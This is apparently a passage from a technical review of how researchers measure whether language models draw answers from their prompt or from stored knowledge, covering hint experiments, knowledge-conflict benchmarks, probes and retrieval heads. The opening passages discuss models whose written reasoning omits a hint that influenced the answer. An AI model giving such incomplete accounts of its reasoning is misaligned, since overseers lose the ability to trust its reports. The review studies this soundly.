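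One of their arguments is that if a model omits the hint only because it is being selective, some of its repeated attempts should mention it. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. The chance stayed below 50% for two Llama models, and more attempts barely raised it for subtler hints.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 89% of the time, but someone who read a single answer would see no mention of it 87% of the time.

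Their other main argument is stronger. They take reasoning that the model wrote with the hint in the prompt but that doesn't mention it, and paste it into a prompt without the hint. The indirect effect of the hint is:

p(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − p(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written without it)

If this is positive, the reasoning itself carried some of the hint's influence. With the professor hint, the effect differed from zero for all three of their main models on all three datasets. The reasoning was therefore not merely decoration added to an answer the model had already settled on. (Some of it may have mentioned the hint after all, because the model that checked for mentions found only 31% of those that people found.)

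Even so, an indirect effect doesn't make the reasoning an honest account, because a misleading argument written to justify the hinted option would also make that option more probable when pasted into another prompt. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the hint's absence from the reasoning doesn't prove the stated reasons were irrelevant. But for someone trying to find out which parts of the prompt mattered, an incomplete account has the same defect as a false one, because it omits a part that mattered.

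### When the answer stays the same

Hint experiments count only answers that switch, but a hint can have just as much effect on an answer that doesn't. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured this by asking three small models the same questions hundreds of times, with and without a hint that a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog favoured a certain option. Even the dog hint had an effect, and one model wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition" in its reasoning.

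On average, a hint added about the same amount to the logit of the hinted option whether that option started out unlikely or likely, at least for starting probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The effect varied widely between questions. The probabilities of the other options shrank in proportion.

Suppose a hint for option B adds 1 to its logit on each of three questions:

| Before the hint | After the hint | Does the most likely answer switch to B? |
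|---|---|---|
| A 45%, B 35% | A 28%, B 59% | Yes |
| A 70%, B 10% | A 60%, B 23% | No |
| B 70% | B 86% | No, it was B already |

The hint is equally strong in all three cases, but an experiment that records only the model's most likely answer would count just the first. The experiment's admission rate therefore comes mostly from questions on which the model was already undecided, and it can't show whether the model's reasoning would mention the hint in the other two cases.

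Sampling many answers to the second question shows the hint's effect, but not which answers it changed. Out of 100 answers, about 23 would be B with the hint, compared with 10 without it. The hint accounts for about 13 of those 23, but the counts don't identify which 13 should have mentioned it. The third question is probably the most common kind in practice, since the documents in a prompt often support what the model would have answered anyway.

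## Did the answer come from the prompt or from what the model already knew?

A model that answers "Paris" when its prompt states that Paris is the capital of France may not have used the statement. In the first section's example, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 with the statement and 0.97 without it. If someone doesn't know whether the model received the statement, a correct answer multiplies the odds that it did by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, by Bayes' rule. A correct answer about the river's code multiplies the odds that the model received the statement of that code by 9,000, because the model would be very unlikely to produce the code without it.

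Researchers therefore often ask the same questions without any documents, as a no-context baseline. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark of documents that change over time, models answered 33.9% of the questions correctly without a document and another 37.0% when given the correct one. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that every model tested judged claims better than chance without evidence, and that adding the evidence raised accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

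A no-context score can overstate what a model knows, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) told six leading models to guess when unsure, and estimated that random guessing would yield correct answers to about 3% of its questions. The problem is larger with multiple-choice questions. On the multiple-choice questions about recent news in *OKBench* (2025), the small model Gemma 3 1B scored 31% without the article and 59% with it.

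The baseline can also understate what a model already knows. A Claude model in *Time Present and Time Past* scored 25.9% without documents, partly because it often declined to answer. With documents it scored 64.4%, the second-highest result. Some of that gain may have come from the model declining less often.

Even an accurate baseline doesn't reveal the source of a particular answer, because a model that could have answered from stored knowledge may still have taken the answer from the document. To separate the two sources, researchers have to make them conflict or remove one.

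### Contradicting what the model knows

If a prompt states that the capital of France is Lyon and the model answers "Lyon", the answer almost certainly came from the prompt. If it answers "Paris", the model may have ignored the statement, or read it and rejected it. Studies of such conflicts often report the memorization ratio, the share of cases in which the model keeps its original answer.

Published figures differ widely. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) compares a 2021 study, where models kept their own answers about 47% of the time, with a later one, where they followed the document about 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped names in existing passages, which left clues to the original answer, while the later study used fluent passages written to support the false one. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to this difference, which is plausible,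 but did not test it directly.

Jeripity Venkata's own experiments used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and measured how well known each subject was by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Five models saw a sentence asserting a false answer. In one condition the sentence simply came before the question. In another, the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. A smaller experiment with 100 questions told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence:

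| Model | Sentence alone, well-known subjects | After answering first, obscure subjects | After answering first, well-known subjects | Told to use own knowledge, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

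When the models had answered first, each one-unit increase in log-popularity (about 2.7 times as many page views) lowered the odds of following the false sentence by 31–40%. For a model that followed the sentence 90% of the time, that would lower the rate to 84–86%. The effect was weakest for Gemini, where it did not hold under every way of counting unclear answers.

This result applies to conversations in which the model has already given an answer. When the sentence appeared alone, four of the five models followed it almost regardless of how famous the subject was, so the 31–40% would be a misleading description of ordinary document search. The models' original answers were also right only 40–62% of the time, so in many of the conflicts the false sentence contradicted a wrong answer rather than a correct one.

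The effect of the instructions matters most for measuring context use. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed the false sentence almost every time. So a model that gives its own answer under other instructions may still have read the sentence. Sometimes it would have to read the sentence to reject it, as when the false answer named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

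A conflict between the prompt and what the model already knew may matter less when the task is to restate information. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn true and false facts into text in four languages. Text written from false facts was rated only 0.05 points less faithful to its input, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also found that a poor choice of AI judge would have made the effect look larger.

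### Persuasion and susceptibility

A memorization ratio is one number for a whole set of questions, and it misses changes in probability that leave the top answer the same. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined two finer measures. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is a KL divergence:

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

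The sum runs over all possible answers a. Here p(a | q) is the probability of an answer averaged over the contexts that might precede the question. The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score over those contexts, which equals the mutual information between context and answer:

χ(q) = Σ p(c) ψ(c, q) = I(C; A | q)

Suppose two equally likely contexts each name a different city as a country's capital, and only those two answers are possible. For an invented country, the model gives whichever city the context names a probability of 0.90. Each city's probability averages 0.50 across the two contexts, and the question's susceptibility is 0.37 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two answers. For France, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 after a context naming Paris and 0.90 after one naming Lyon, so the susceptibility is 0.02 nats.

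Du and colleagues tested six Pythia models, whose training data is public, on 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language. For each kind, they used 50 real names and 50 invented ones, which a model cannot have stored facts about. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real names were significantly less susceptible to context in the prompt than answers about invented names for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact when the question was open, and for 61 when it was a yes-or-no question. The smallest model showed no significant difference, perhaps because it had little stored knowledge.

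They also counted how often each name appeared near its answer in the training data. The correlation between this count and susceptibility was only −0.23, but the highest susceptibility scores fell more clearly as the count rose. Susceptibility was usually low for names that often appeared near their answers, but could be high or low for names that rarely did.

For computational reasons, Du and colleagues approximated the distribution over answers with the distribution over the next token. This approximation can miss a change from one answer to another when both begin with the same token, as "New York" and "New Delhi" might.

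Like any KL divergence, the persuasion score measures the size of a change but not its direction. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, therefore introduced a targeted persuasion score:

TPS = (distance from target without context) − (distance from target with context)

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, given how much work it takes to move a unit of probability between any two answers. In the simplest version, the score is the increase in the target answer's probability. The river sentence scores about 0.90 and the Paris sentence 0.02. Unlike log-likelihood, this version gives no extra weight to increases from near zero.

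Other measures of error can give partial credit. Suppose the target is a film rating of 9 on a scale from 0 to 9, and a review moves all of the model's probability from 3 to 7. The simplest version of the score is zero, while a version based on the distance between ratings gives 4/9, or 0.44.

### Passages that help, contradict or distract

Search systems often retrieve irrelevant passages as well as useful ones, so a model that follows everything in its prompt is also unreliable. *CUB* (Context Utilisation Benchmark; Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests both problems. It compares seven techniques for controlling how much a model relies on context, across 11 models. The techniques include new prompts, further training, changing how the model selects tokens, and suppressing internal components that favour context or memory.

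They gave each model supporting, conflicting and irrelevant contexts from three datasets. CounterFact contains short artificial statements, NQ contains questions with Wikipedia passages, and DRUID contains real claims with evidence from the internet. With a supporting or conflicting context, a model scores 1 if it gives the answer the context promotes and 0 otherwise. With an irrelevant context, it scores 1 if it gives the same answer as it gave without any context.

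No technique was best in every case. Techniques that made models more likely to follow conflicting passages also tended to make them worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. The average gain across all contexts was close to zero on NQ and DRUID. On NQ, for example, a further-trained Qwen 32B model scored 74.2 on relevant contexts but only 46.3 on irrelevant ones. A Qwen 7B model that checked its contexts and answers in separate steps scored 59.1 on relevant contexts and 73.3 on irrelevant ones.

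Three techniques brought models to near-perfect scores on CounterFact's artificial conflicting statements but brought no comparable gains on NQ or DRUID. Models that were more confident before seeing the context followed conflicting statements less often on CounterFact (correlation −0.44), but not on NQ (+0.09) or DRUID (+0.26). A model's tendency to resist one-sentence contradictions may therefore be a poor predictor of how it treats a full retrieved document.

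The supporting statements in CounterFact were chosen because models had already memorised the facts in them, so a model can score well on these statements without using them. The irrelevant contexts in DRUID make up only 0.4% of its test set, or about 17 examples, so scores on them are very imprecise.

Researchers also disagree about what a model should do when a context doesn't help. Under Hagström and colleagues' rule, it should keep its original answer, even a wrong one. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) instead pairs each context with an altered version that differs only in the key information. The model should answer from the original context and abstain when given the altered one. A model that correctly answers both times from stored knowledge passes under Hagström and colleagues' rule but fails the paired test.

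Irrelevant text can also change what a model retrieves from memory, which complicates any comparison with a no-context baseline. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on a set of factual questions fell even when the added context was true or was the model's own earlier answer. With false context, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 22.4%. A wrong answer after reading a document may therefore come from disrupted recall rather than from anything the document states.

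### Replacing the familiar names

Contradictions are an unusual test because the model has to choose between two answers. Another test replaces the people, places and dates throughout a document with invented ones, so that the model has no stored answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) did this with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme. It has 12 questions for each introduction and ten fictitious versions of each. Rules kept the logic intact, so that events stayed in order and the numbers of dead and injured still added up to the number of casualties.

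All nine models tested did significantly worse on the fictitious versions of questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the document, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy over all questions, but it still fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so it made 1.78 times as many errors. More reasoning did not remove the gap. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort.

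Recalling the real answer instead of reasoning explains few of the models' mistakes on reasoning questions. Tighidet and colleagues checked how often a wrong answer about a fictitious document matched the correct answer about the real one, and found a match in only 1.0–3.2% of failures on these questions.

This doesn't show that the models avoid recall on the real documents. Once the researchers replaced Apollo and all its astronauts, little in the text would remind a model of the real answer. On the original article, the same model might correctly recall the answer, which would add to its advantage on familiar text even if it never gave the real answer when reading the fictitious version. A better test of recall would keep the famous names and change only the facts that the questions ask about.

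In a related experiment, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the details with invented ones. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. This suggests that mixing familiar and invented facts causes difficulties beyond unfamiliarity, such as conflicts with what the model knows about the remaining real names.

Fictitious text might also simply be harder to read. Questions with the same answer in both versions provide some evidence against this. On these, the change in reasoning accuracy ranged from a 6.0-point fall to a 1.5-point rise, and only three of the nine models did significantly worse. However, these questions differ from the ones whose answers changed, so the comparison can't show why familiarity helps.

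### Reading the source from the model's internal state

All the tests so far infer an answer's source from how the output changes. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) instead trained probes to identify the source from the model's internal state. They needed training examples with only one possible source, so they first tested whether each of three models could recall a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. When a model could, they deleted the name from the passage so that stored knowledge was the only source; otherwise they left it in, so that the model had to get it from the passage.

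The best probes scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect, on passages from articles they had not trained on. Classifiers that saw only the words of the passage scored 0.65–0.68, so the wording alone was enough to predict some of the answers, but not most.

The probes also worked on other datasets, with accuracies of 0.92 to over 0.99. These figures are less impressive than they look, because one dataset had a passage for every question and the other had none. A probe that merely detected the presence of a passage would have done well on both. Brink and colleagues therefore ran three further checks on a simple linear probe:

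- **Irrelevant context.** They paired questions that the model could answer from memory with unrelated passages. The probe attributed 92% of the answers to stored knowledge, so it was not just detecting a passage.
- **Decoys.** They put the correct answer, word for word, into an unrelated passage. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe fell to 0.541, close to chance. Matching words therefore misled both probes, the complex one almost completely.
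- **Both sources available.** When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context. It was therefore not just detecting whether the model knew the fact.

The last result is the most interesting because it covers cases that a no-context baseline can't resolve. It suggests that models usually take an answer from the prompt even when they could have recalled it. But these examples have no independent label for the answer's source, so the 87.1% is only as reliable as the probe. The probe may partly be detecting that the answer appears in a relevant passage, whether or not the model took it from there. Checking this would require changing the model's internal state and seeing whether the answer's source changes.

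### When training already contained the passage

If models usually read answers from the prompt even when they could have recalled them, removal tests will miss much of that reading. Trinh and colleagues tested what happens to attribution scores when a model learns the content of the passages. They fine-tuned three models on documents related to a set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Without any context, accuracy on the questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B, so the models had learned a great deal from the documents.

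Each question came with six passages in random order, three from the fine-tuning documents and three that drew on documents held out of the fine-tuning. Trinh and colleagues ranked the passages separately for the original and fine-tuned models, using four attribution methods that included ContextCite and a fast form of leave-one-out.

The rank-biased overlap between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. This measure gives most weight to the top positions and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. With the settings used, two random rankings of six passages would score 0.31–0.33 on average, so the lowest scores were barely better than chance.

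Trinh and colleagues want scores to reflect the knowledge a passage contains, so they regard the change in ranking after fine-tuning as a fault in the methods. But a ranking that measures the text's effect should change, because fine-tuning gave the model another source for what some of the passages contain. The experiment also did not test a model fine-tuned on unrelated documents, so some of the disagreement between rankings may come from fine-tuning in general, or from noise in ranking passages whose scores are all small.

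They also measured whether the top-ranked passages were sufficient and necessary for correct answers from the original model:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top passages) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

For Qwen3-32B, the three passages ranked highest by one method, TracLLM, had a sufficiency of 1.00 but a necessity of 0.44. Those passages alone provided the full benefit of the context, but removing them lost less than half of that benefit because the other three passages could provide much of it too.

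In a second test, Trinh and colleagues used the attribution scores to label each passage as a contribution from the context or from the model's weights. Two of the methods counted a passage as context if it had more than an average share of the total score, and as weights otherwise. The other two compared each passage's score with how well the model could answer without context. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

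The test was almost bound to give a result near chance. It included only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without context, so neither kind of passage could add much. The labels also recorded where each passage came from, not whether the model used it. A held-out passage that had no effect on the answer would get a low score, and the rule would then mislabel it. The result is good evidence that attribution scores can't identify a passage's origin, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong about the passage's effect.

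Trinh and colleagues are right that removing a passage from the prompt can't remove what the model learned from it. That stored knowledge acts like the second copy of the river sentence. The Paris sentence's score of 0.02 nats therefore correctly measures the text's effect, but the score would be the same whether the model ignored the sentence and recalled "Paris", or copied "Paris" from the sentence but would have recalled it without the sentence.

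Replacing the sentence gives more information than deleting it. Suppose changing "Paris" to "Lyon" in the prompt lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.99 to 0.05. The log-probability falls by 3.0 nats, compared with 0.02 for deletion, which shows that the model can take the answer from that sentence. This doesn't show that the model did so when the sentence was true, because the model may process a surprising name differently from an expected one.

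### Should a model follow a false document?

Tests that give a model a false context often count an answer as successful if it follows that context, but users only sometimes want this. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a news article, where a summary should report what the article says, but a critique of its objectivity may require outside knowledge. The document may also be right where the model's knowledge is out of date, and then the model should follow the document.

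Relying on prior knowledge counts as correct in some benchmarks and as a failure in others. *When Context Misleads* (2026) gives models worked examples that follow a rule that doesn't hold in reality, then asks a question about the real world. A model fails if it applies the rule from the examples. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) considers the reverse problem, in which a model asked for a neutral summary of a false claim weakens "proved" to "suggests" or adds its own correction. The paper attributes this to alignment training, which developers use to make models behave as intended.

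A model should follow a false document when the task is to report, translate or analyse what it contains. When the user asks what is true, the model shouldn't simply repeat the document. It is usually most useful to point out the conflict between the document and what the model learned in training, so the user can check which is right. An answer such as "The document gives Lyon, but the capital of France is Paris" would count as resistance under many scoring rules, although it shows that the model read the document.

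## Can a model hold the answer internally and still not give it?

A model that answers "Paris" when its prompt gives Lyon may have taken in the sentence about Lyon without using it. Laubrock found a similar gap in the first section's experiment, where probes of the models' internal states separated human from AI text much better than the models' answers did. Researchers trace such information from the prompt to the output to find where it gets lost.

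Each layer of a model has two parts. One contains the attention heads, often about 32 of them. Each head computes its own weights for the earlier positions and brings in its own mixture of what they hold. The other part, called the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately and supplies much of the model's stored knowledge. Both parts add their results to the internal state. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the last position into a raw score for every possible next token, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. (ContextCite's logits were different, because each came from the probability of a whole response.)

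### Heads that copy from the prompt

Some attention heads specialise in copying. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found them with needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a short statement in a long unrelated text and then ask about it. A head counted as copying a token if it gave its largest weight to that token in the hidden statement and the model wrote the same token next. A head's retrieval score is the share of the statement's tokens that it copies. Only about 3–6% of heads had an average score above 0.1, and these became known as retrieval heads.

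The researchers then masked these heads (switched off their output). With about 50 masked, roughly 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle tests fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered the scores much less. With only the strongest heads masked, the model left out parts of the hidden statement, and with more masked it made up an answer. In one case the statement recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the masked model recommended going to the beach.

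Retrieval heads also mattered in other tasks that depend on the prompt. Masking them lowered F1 scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. On exam-style questions, masking barely affected performance when the model answered directly, but lowered it considerably when the model wrote out its reasoning first, probably because the model has to refer back to the question as it reasons.

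Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the masking test with random five-character passphrases, which a model can't know from training. Masking 87 of the 1,024 heads in OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads left accuracy unchanged. Exactly which heads do the copying is less clear. When Bayram compared two ways of detecting them in Qwen2.5-7B, only 22% of the heads picked by either method were picked by both.

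The heads that copy also change from token to token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that Llama-3.1-8B used 238 of its 1,024 heads for copying in total, but only about 13 for any single token. Masking the heads that were copying for each token damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number from a fixed list. When the researchers masked a few heads, others took over some of the copying, though accuracy still fell to zero once they had masked 20. Testing one head at a time can therefore mislead, just as deleting one of two copies of the river sentence can.

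In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) used retrieval heads to improve Llama-3.1-8B. They generated answers with the model and with a copy whose retrieval heads they had masked, then trained the model to prefer its own answers to the copy's. Its average score on HELMET, a set of long-document tasks, rose from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens. When they masked other heads in the copy instead, the score rose to 47.19, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on choosing retrieval heads. For Qwen3-8B at that length, masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads.

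The original copying score misses heads that transform what they read. For example, if a prompt gave the river's code in words and the model had to answer in digits, a head could fetch the code without attending to a token that matches the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) instead measures how much each head's output adds to the logit of the answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues, in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, choose heads by their attention between question and context in realistic tasks. Heads can also be specific to a task. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), masking heads selected for a particular counting task affected which item the model listed next.

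### Why attention is weak evidence

A large attention weight shows that a head took information from a position, but not that the answer depended on it. The information may have been irrelevant to the answer, or later layers may have left that information unused or cancelled it.

*Learning What Matters* (2026) tested this with prompts that give the same item several values in turn, where only the last is correct. In every example, the blocks of text that received the most attention included at least one outdated value. The model spread 90% of its attention over 13 to 15 of the 32 blocks, but only about 1.5 blocks measurably affected the answer.

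A model can attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) found that models reading text from images attended to the evidence almost as strongly when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. It would therefore have been hard to tell from the attention weights alone which answers were wrong.

A head's direct contribution to a logit is a more relevant measure, but it can also be misleading about the effect of removing the head. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined 147 cases in which Qwen-2.5-72B gave a determinant (a number computed from a grid of numbers) the wrong sign. The wrong sign's logit led the right one's by 5.19 on average, and the head that seemed most responsible contributed 0.36 of that lead. Removing the head reduced the lead by only 0.17 and corrected none of the errors. In a Gemma model, the late heads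 contributed nothing directly, but removing them still changed the lead because they acted through later MLPs.

### How a document overrides stored knowledge

Removing a component can show that an answer depends on it, but not which route its effect takes through the model. Activation patching can separate the routes because it lets researchers change one part of the model while holding another at its normal value.

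Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, used it to study models that accept both text and pictures. Each prompt contained a false statement about a person, building or artwork, then the subject's name or picture, and then a question. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the answer it had learned in training 2% of the time if the prompt named the building, and 83% of the time if the prompt showed a picture. The gap was small for Gemma-3-27B, and close to zero in most models for questions about birth years.

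When a model reads a familiar name, the MLPs at that position normally add facts about it from training. The researchers tested whether a contradicting statement prevents this. They first blocked attention from the name to the statement, and the model shifted strongly towards its stored answer. When they blocked attention again but substituted the MLP outputs from the normal run, most of the shift disappeared. The statement had therefore worked mainly by reducing how much of the stored fact the MLPs added.

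Neither intervention made much difference with pictures. Paraselli and colleagues think the model needs more layers to recognise a picture than a name, so the contradiction arrives too late to suppress the stored fact. Other research, reviewed by Jeripity Venkata, has found some attention heads that mainly bring in stored knowledge and others that mainly bring in context, though neither kind has only one function.

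### V-information by layer

If information from the prompt competes with stored knowledge as it passes through the network, the right answer might be easier to read partway through than at the end. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* by computing each layer's V-information, or usable information, which measures how well the answer supported by the context can be predicted from that layer's internal state alone. To get a prediction from a middle layer, they skipped the remaining layers and applied the model's own final step directly, a technique called the logit lens.

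V-information can rise from layer to layer because attention brings in information from other positions and because each layer can rearrange what is already there into a form that the final step can use. Yuan and colleagues found that V-information rose through the middle layers but then levelled off or fell. In one example, the context supported "Google", which was the most probable answer after layer 26, but the model's final answer was "Apple".

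The logit lens uses one fixed predictor, the model's final step, rather than the best predictor in a family, so a low value in an early layer may only mean that this step can't decode that layer. A fall in the last layers is easier to interpret because the same step produces the model's actual output from the final layer, so the later layers must have moved probability away from the answer in the context.

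Yuan and colleagues then multiplied the internal state at one well-chosen layer by 5. On CounterFact's short artificial statements, this raised Llama2-7B's score for following the context from 54.3 to 75.0. Taking the answer from the best layer and skipping the later layers gave 70.8, so most of the gain didn't require amplification. With amplification, the score rose from 42.5 to 69.6 on statements that didn't match what the model already knew, but only from 90.9 to 91.3 on those that did. These results fit the idea that stored knowledge regains influence in the last layers.

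### No answer or the wrong answer

When a probe finds a fact about Google or Apple, it could be reading either the prompt or the model's memory. Karim and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* by using arbitrary pairings. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and the model must then give the value of KEY1. A harder task gives one key three values in turn, and the model must give the first. The answer is always a single token, which the researchers compare with about 49 other candidate words.

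They divide errors into two kinds with a pair of differences between logits:

gate gap = highest logit of any candidate − highest logit of any other token

value gap = logit of the right value − highest logit of any other candidate

If the gate gap is negative, the model's top token isn't a candidate, so the model hasn't really answered. If the gate gap is positive but the value gap is negative, the model has answered with the wrong candidate.

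Karim and colleagues conclude that most errors in their hard cases are wrong candidates. That depends heavily on the filler. Their main experiments used filler that repeats the wrong value 12 times, but they also tried filler made of one repeated token. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on the KEY1 task:

| Filler | Filler length in tokens | Correct | Errors with no candidate | Errors with the wrong candidate |
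|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the wrong value | 256 | 10.7% | 35% | 65% |
| Repeats the wrong value | 1,024 | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| One repeated token | 256 | 2.6% | 79% | 21% |
| One repeated token | 1,024 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A third task, which assigns only one value, gives the clearest example of a model that has information but doesn't give it. After 256 tokens of the repeated-token filler, Qwen2.5-3B never gave the right value, yet that value had a higher logit than every other candidate in 78% of trials. The model may simply have kept repeating the filler. The information is visible in the logits, so no probe is needed to find it.

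For the wrong-candidate errors, Karim and colleagues trained probes on the internal state at the last position. After 256 tokens of filler that repeats the wrong value, a probe of Qwen2.5-3B's final layer recovered the right value on 73.9% of these errors, compared with 8.3% for a probe of a middle layer. With 512 tokens, the final-layer probe recovered it on 39.0%. Guessing among the 50 candidates would be right 2% of the time.

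That baseline is too low. Each of these prompts assigns only two values, so a probe that could detect which candidates had been assigned would reach 50% by choosing between them at random. The filler also repeats the wrong value but not the right one, so a probe could pick out the right value by its frequency, without any information about which key it belongs to. The 73.9% is good evidence that the word "apple" is still detectable in the final state, but weaker evidence that the state links "apple" to KEY1.

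### From accuracy to information

Karim and colleagues call the share of available information that a model uses its routing efficiency:

routing efficiency = I_used / I_avail

These are the used and available information from the first section, with the candidate the model ranks highest counting as its output. The ratio lies between 0 and 1. Measuring either quantity directly is difficult, so they use Fano's inequality, which gives the least information that is compatible with a given error rate. For M equally likely candidates and an error rate ε:

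I_used ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

ln M is the uncertainty before anyone sees the model's choice. The two terms after it are the most uncertainty that can remain afterwards. Someone who sees the choice may not know whether it is wrong, which is worth at most h(ε). If it is wrong, any of the other M − 1 candidates could be right.

In the experiment with the probe, the model ranked the right value first among the candidates in 25.5% of trials, so ε is 0.745. With 50 candidates, the bound is:

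3.912 − 0.568 − 2.899 = 0.445 nats

Karim and colleagues round this to 0.45. Putting the probe's accuracy of 0.739 into the same formula gives 3.912 − 0.574 − 1.016, or about 2.32 nats.

The 0.45 covers all trials, but the 2.32 covers only those in which the model chose the wrong candidate, so dividing the first by the second doesn't show that the model used 19% of the information it had. Some values may also be more common than others among the errors, in which case the formula's assumption that all candidates are equally likely would fail there. Karim and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the 2.32 only as a rough guide.

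Even two valid minimums would not give a useful ratio. If a model used at least 0.45 nats and had at least 2.32 available, out of a possible 3.91, its efficiency could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 1. Subtraction works better, because Karim and colleagues prove that if a probe's predictions share more information with the right value than the model's choices do, the model failed to use at least the difference. Both measurements would need to come from the same trials.

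A model can use a lot of information and still have a low Fano bound. Suppose the 50 candidates were paired, and a model always gave the other member of the pair, such as "banana" for "apple" and "apple" for "banana". Its accuracy would be zero and its bound close to zero, but anyone who knew the pairs could work out the right value from each answer, so the mutual information would be the full 3.91 nats.

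### Where the right value loses out

Karim and colleagues used activation patching to look for the layers responsible. They paired prompts that differ only in their filler, which is random tokens in one and repeats the wrong value in the other. They then copied the output of one attention or MLP layer from the first run into the second and measured:

restoration = (m_patched − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt)

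Here m is how far the right value's logit exceeds its competitor's. A restoration of 1 means the copied output fully repaired the damage, and 0 means it did nothing. Copying the outputs of late attention layers helped in all three models, with a restoration of up to 0.36 for a single layer in Gemma-2-2B. Copying the last MLP layer's output made the damage worse in a Qwen model (−0.20) and in Gemma (−0.19), but repaired a little of it in Llama-3.2-3B (+0.07).

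The paper concludes that late MLPs damage correct pairings, but the negative values don't really support this. If the MLP's output in the misleading prompt had caused the error, replacing it with output from the clean prompt should have helped. Instead, it helped only slightly in Llama and made things worse in Qwen and Gemma, possibly because the last MLP in those two models reduces the lead of whichever candidate is ahead. In the clean run that is usually the right value, so the copied output would count against that value. The attention results are more convincing and fit the earlier finding that retrieval depends on a small number of heads.

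### A baseline with the evidence redacted

How much evidence a model needs depends on what it would have answered without it. To measure this, Karim and colleagues replace "apple" in the KEY1 line with the word REDACTED and leave everything else in place, including the competing value. Unlike ordinary deletion, this keeps the prompt's format and most of its length. The probability that the model still gives the right value is its starting point, p₀. Reaching a probability of p from there takes a KL divergence of at least:

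p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p₀)]

They call this quantity "bits-to-trust". Their example raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.9, which they say takes 2.25 nats, or 3.2 bits. This appears to be a misprint, because the formula gives 2.601 − 0.225, or about 2.38 nats, which is 3.43 bits.

The word REDACTED indicates to the model that something is missing, which may make it less likely to guess. Karim and colleagues point out that this tends to lower p₀, which makes the amount of evidence needed appear larger. They suggest trying several kinds of removal and relying only on conclusions that hold for all of them.

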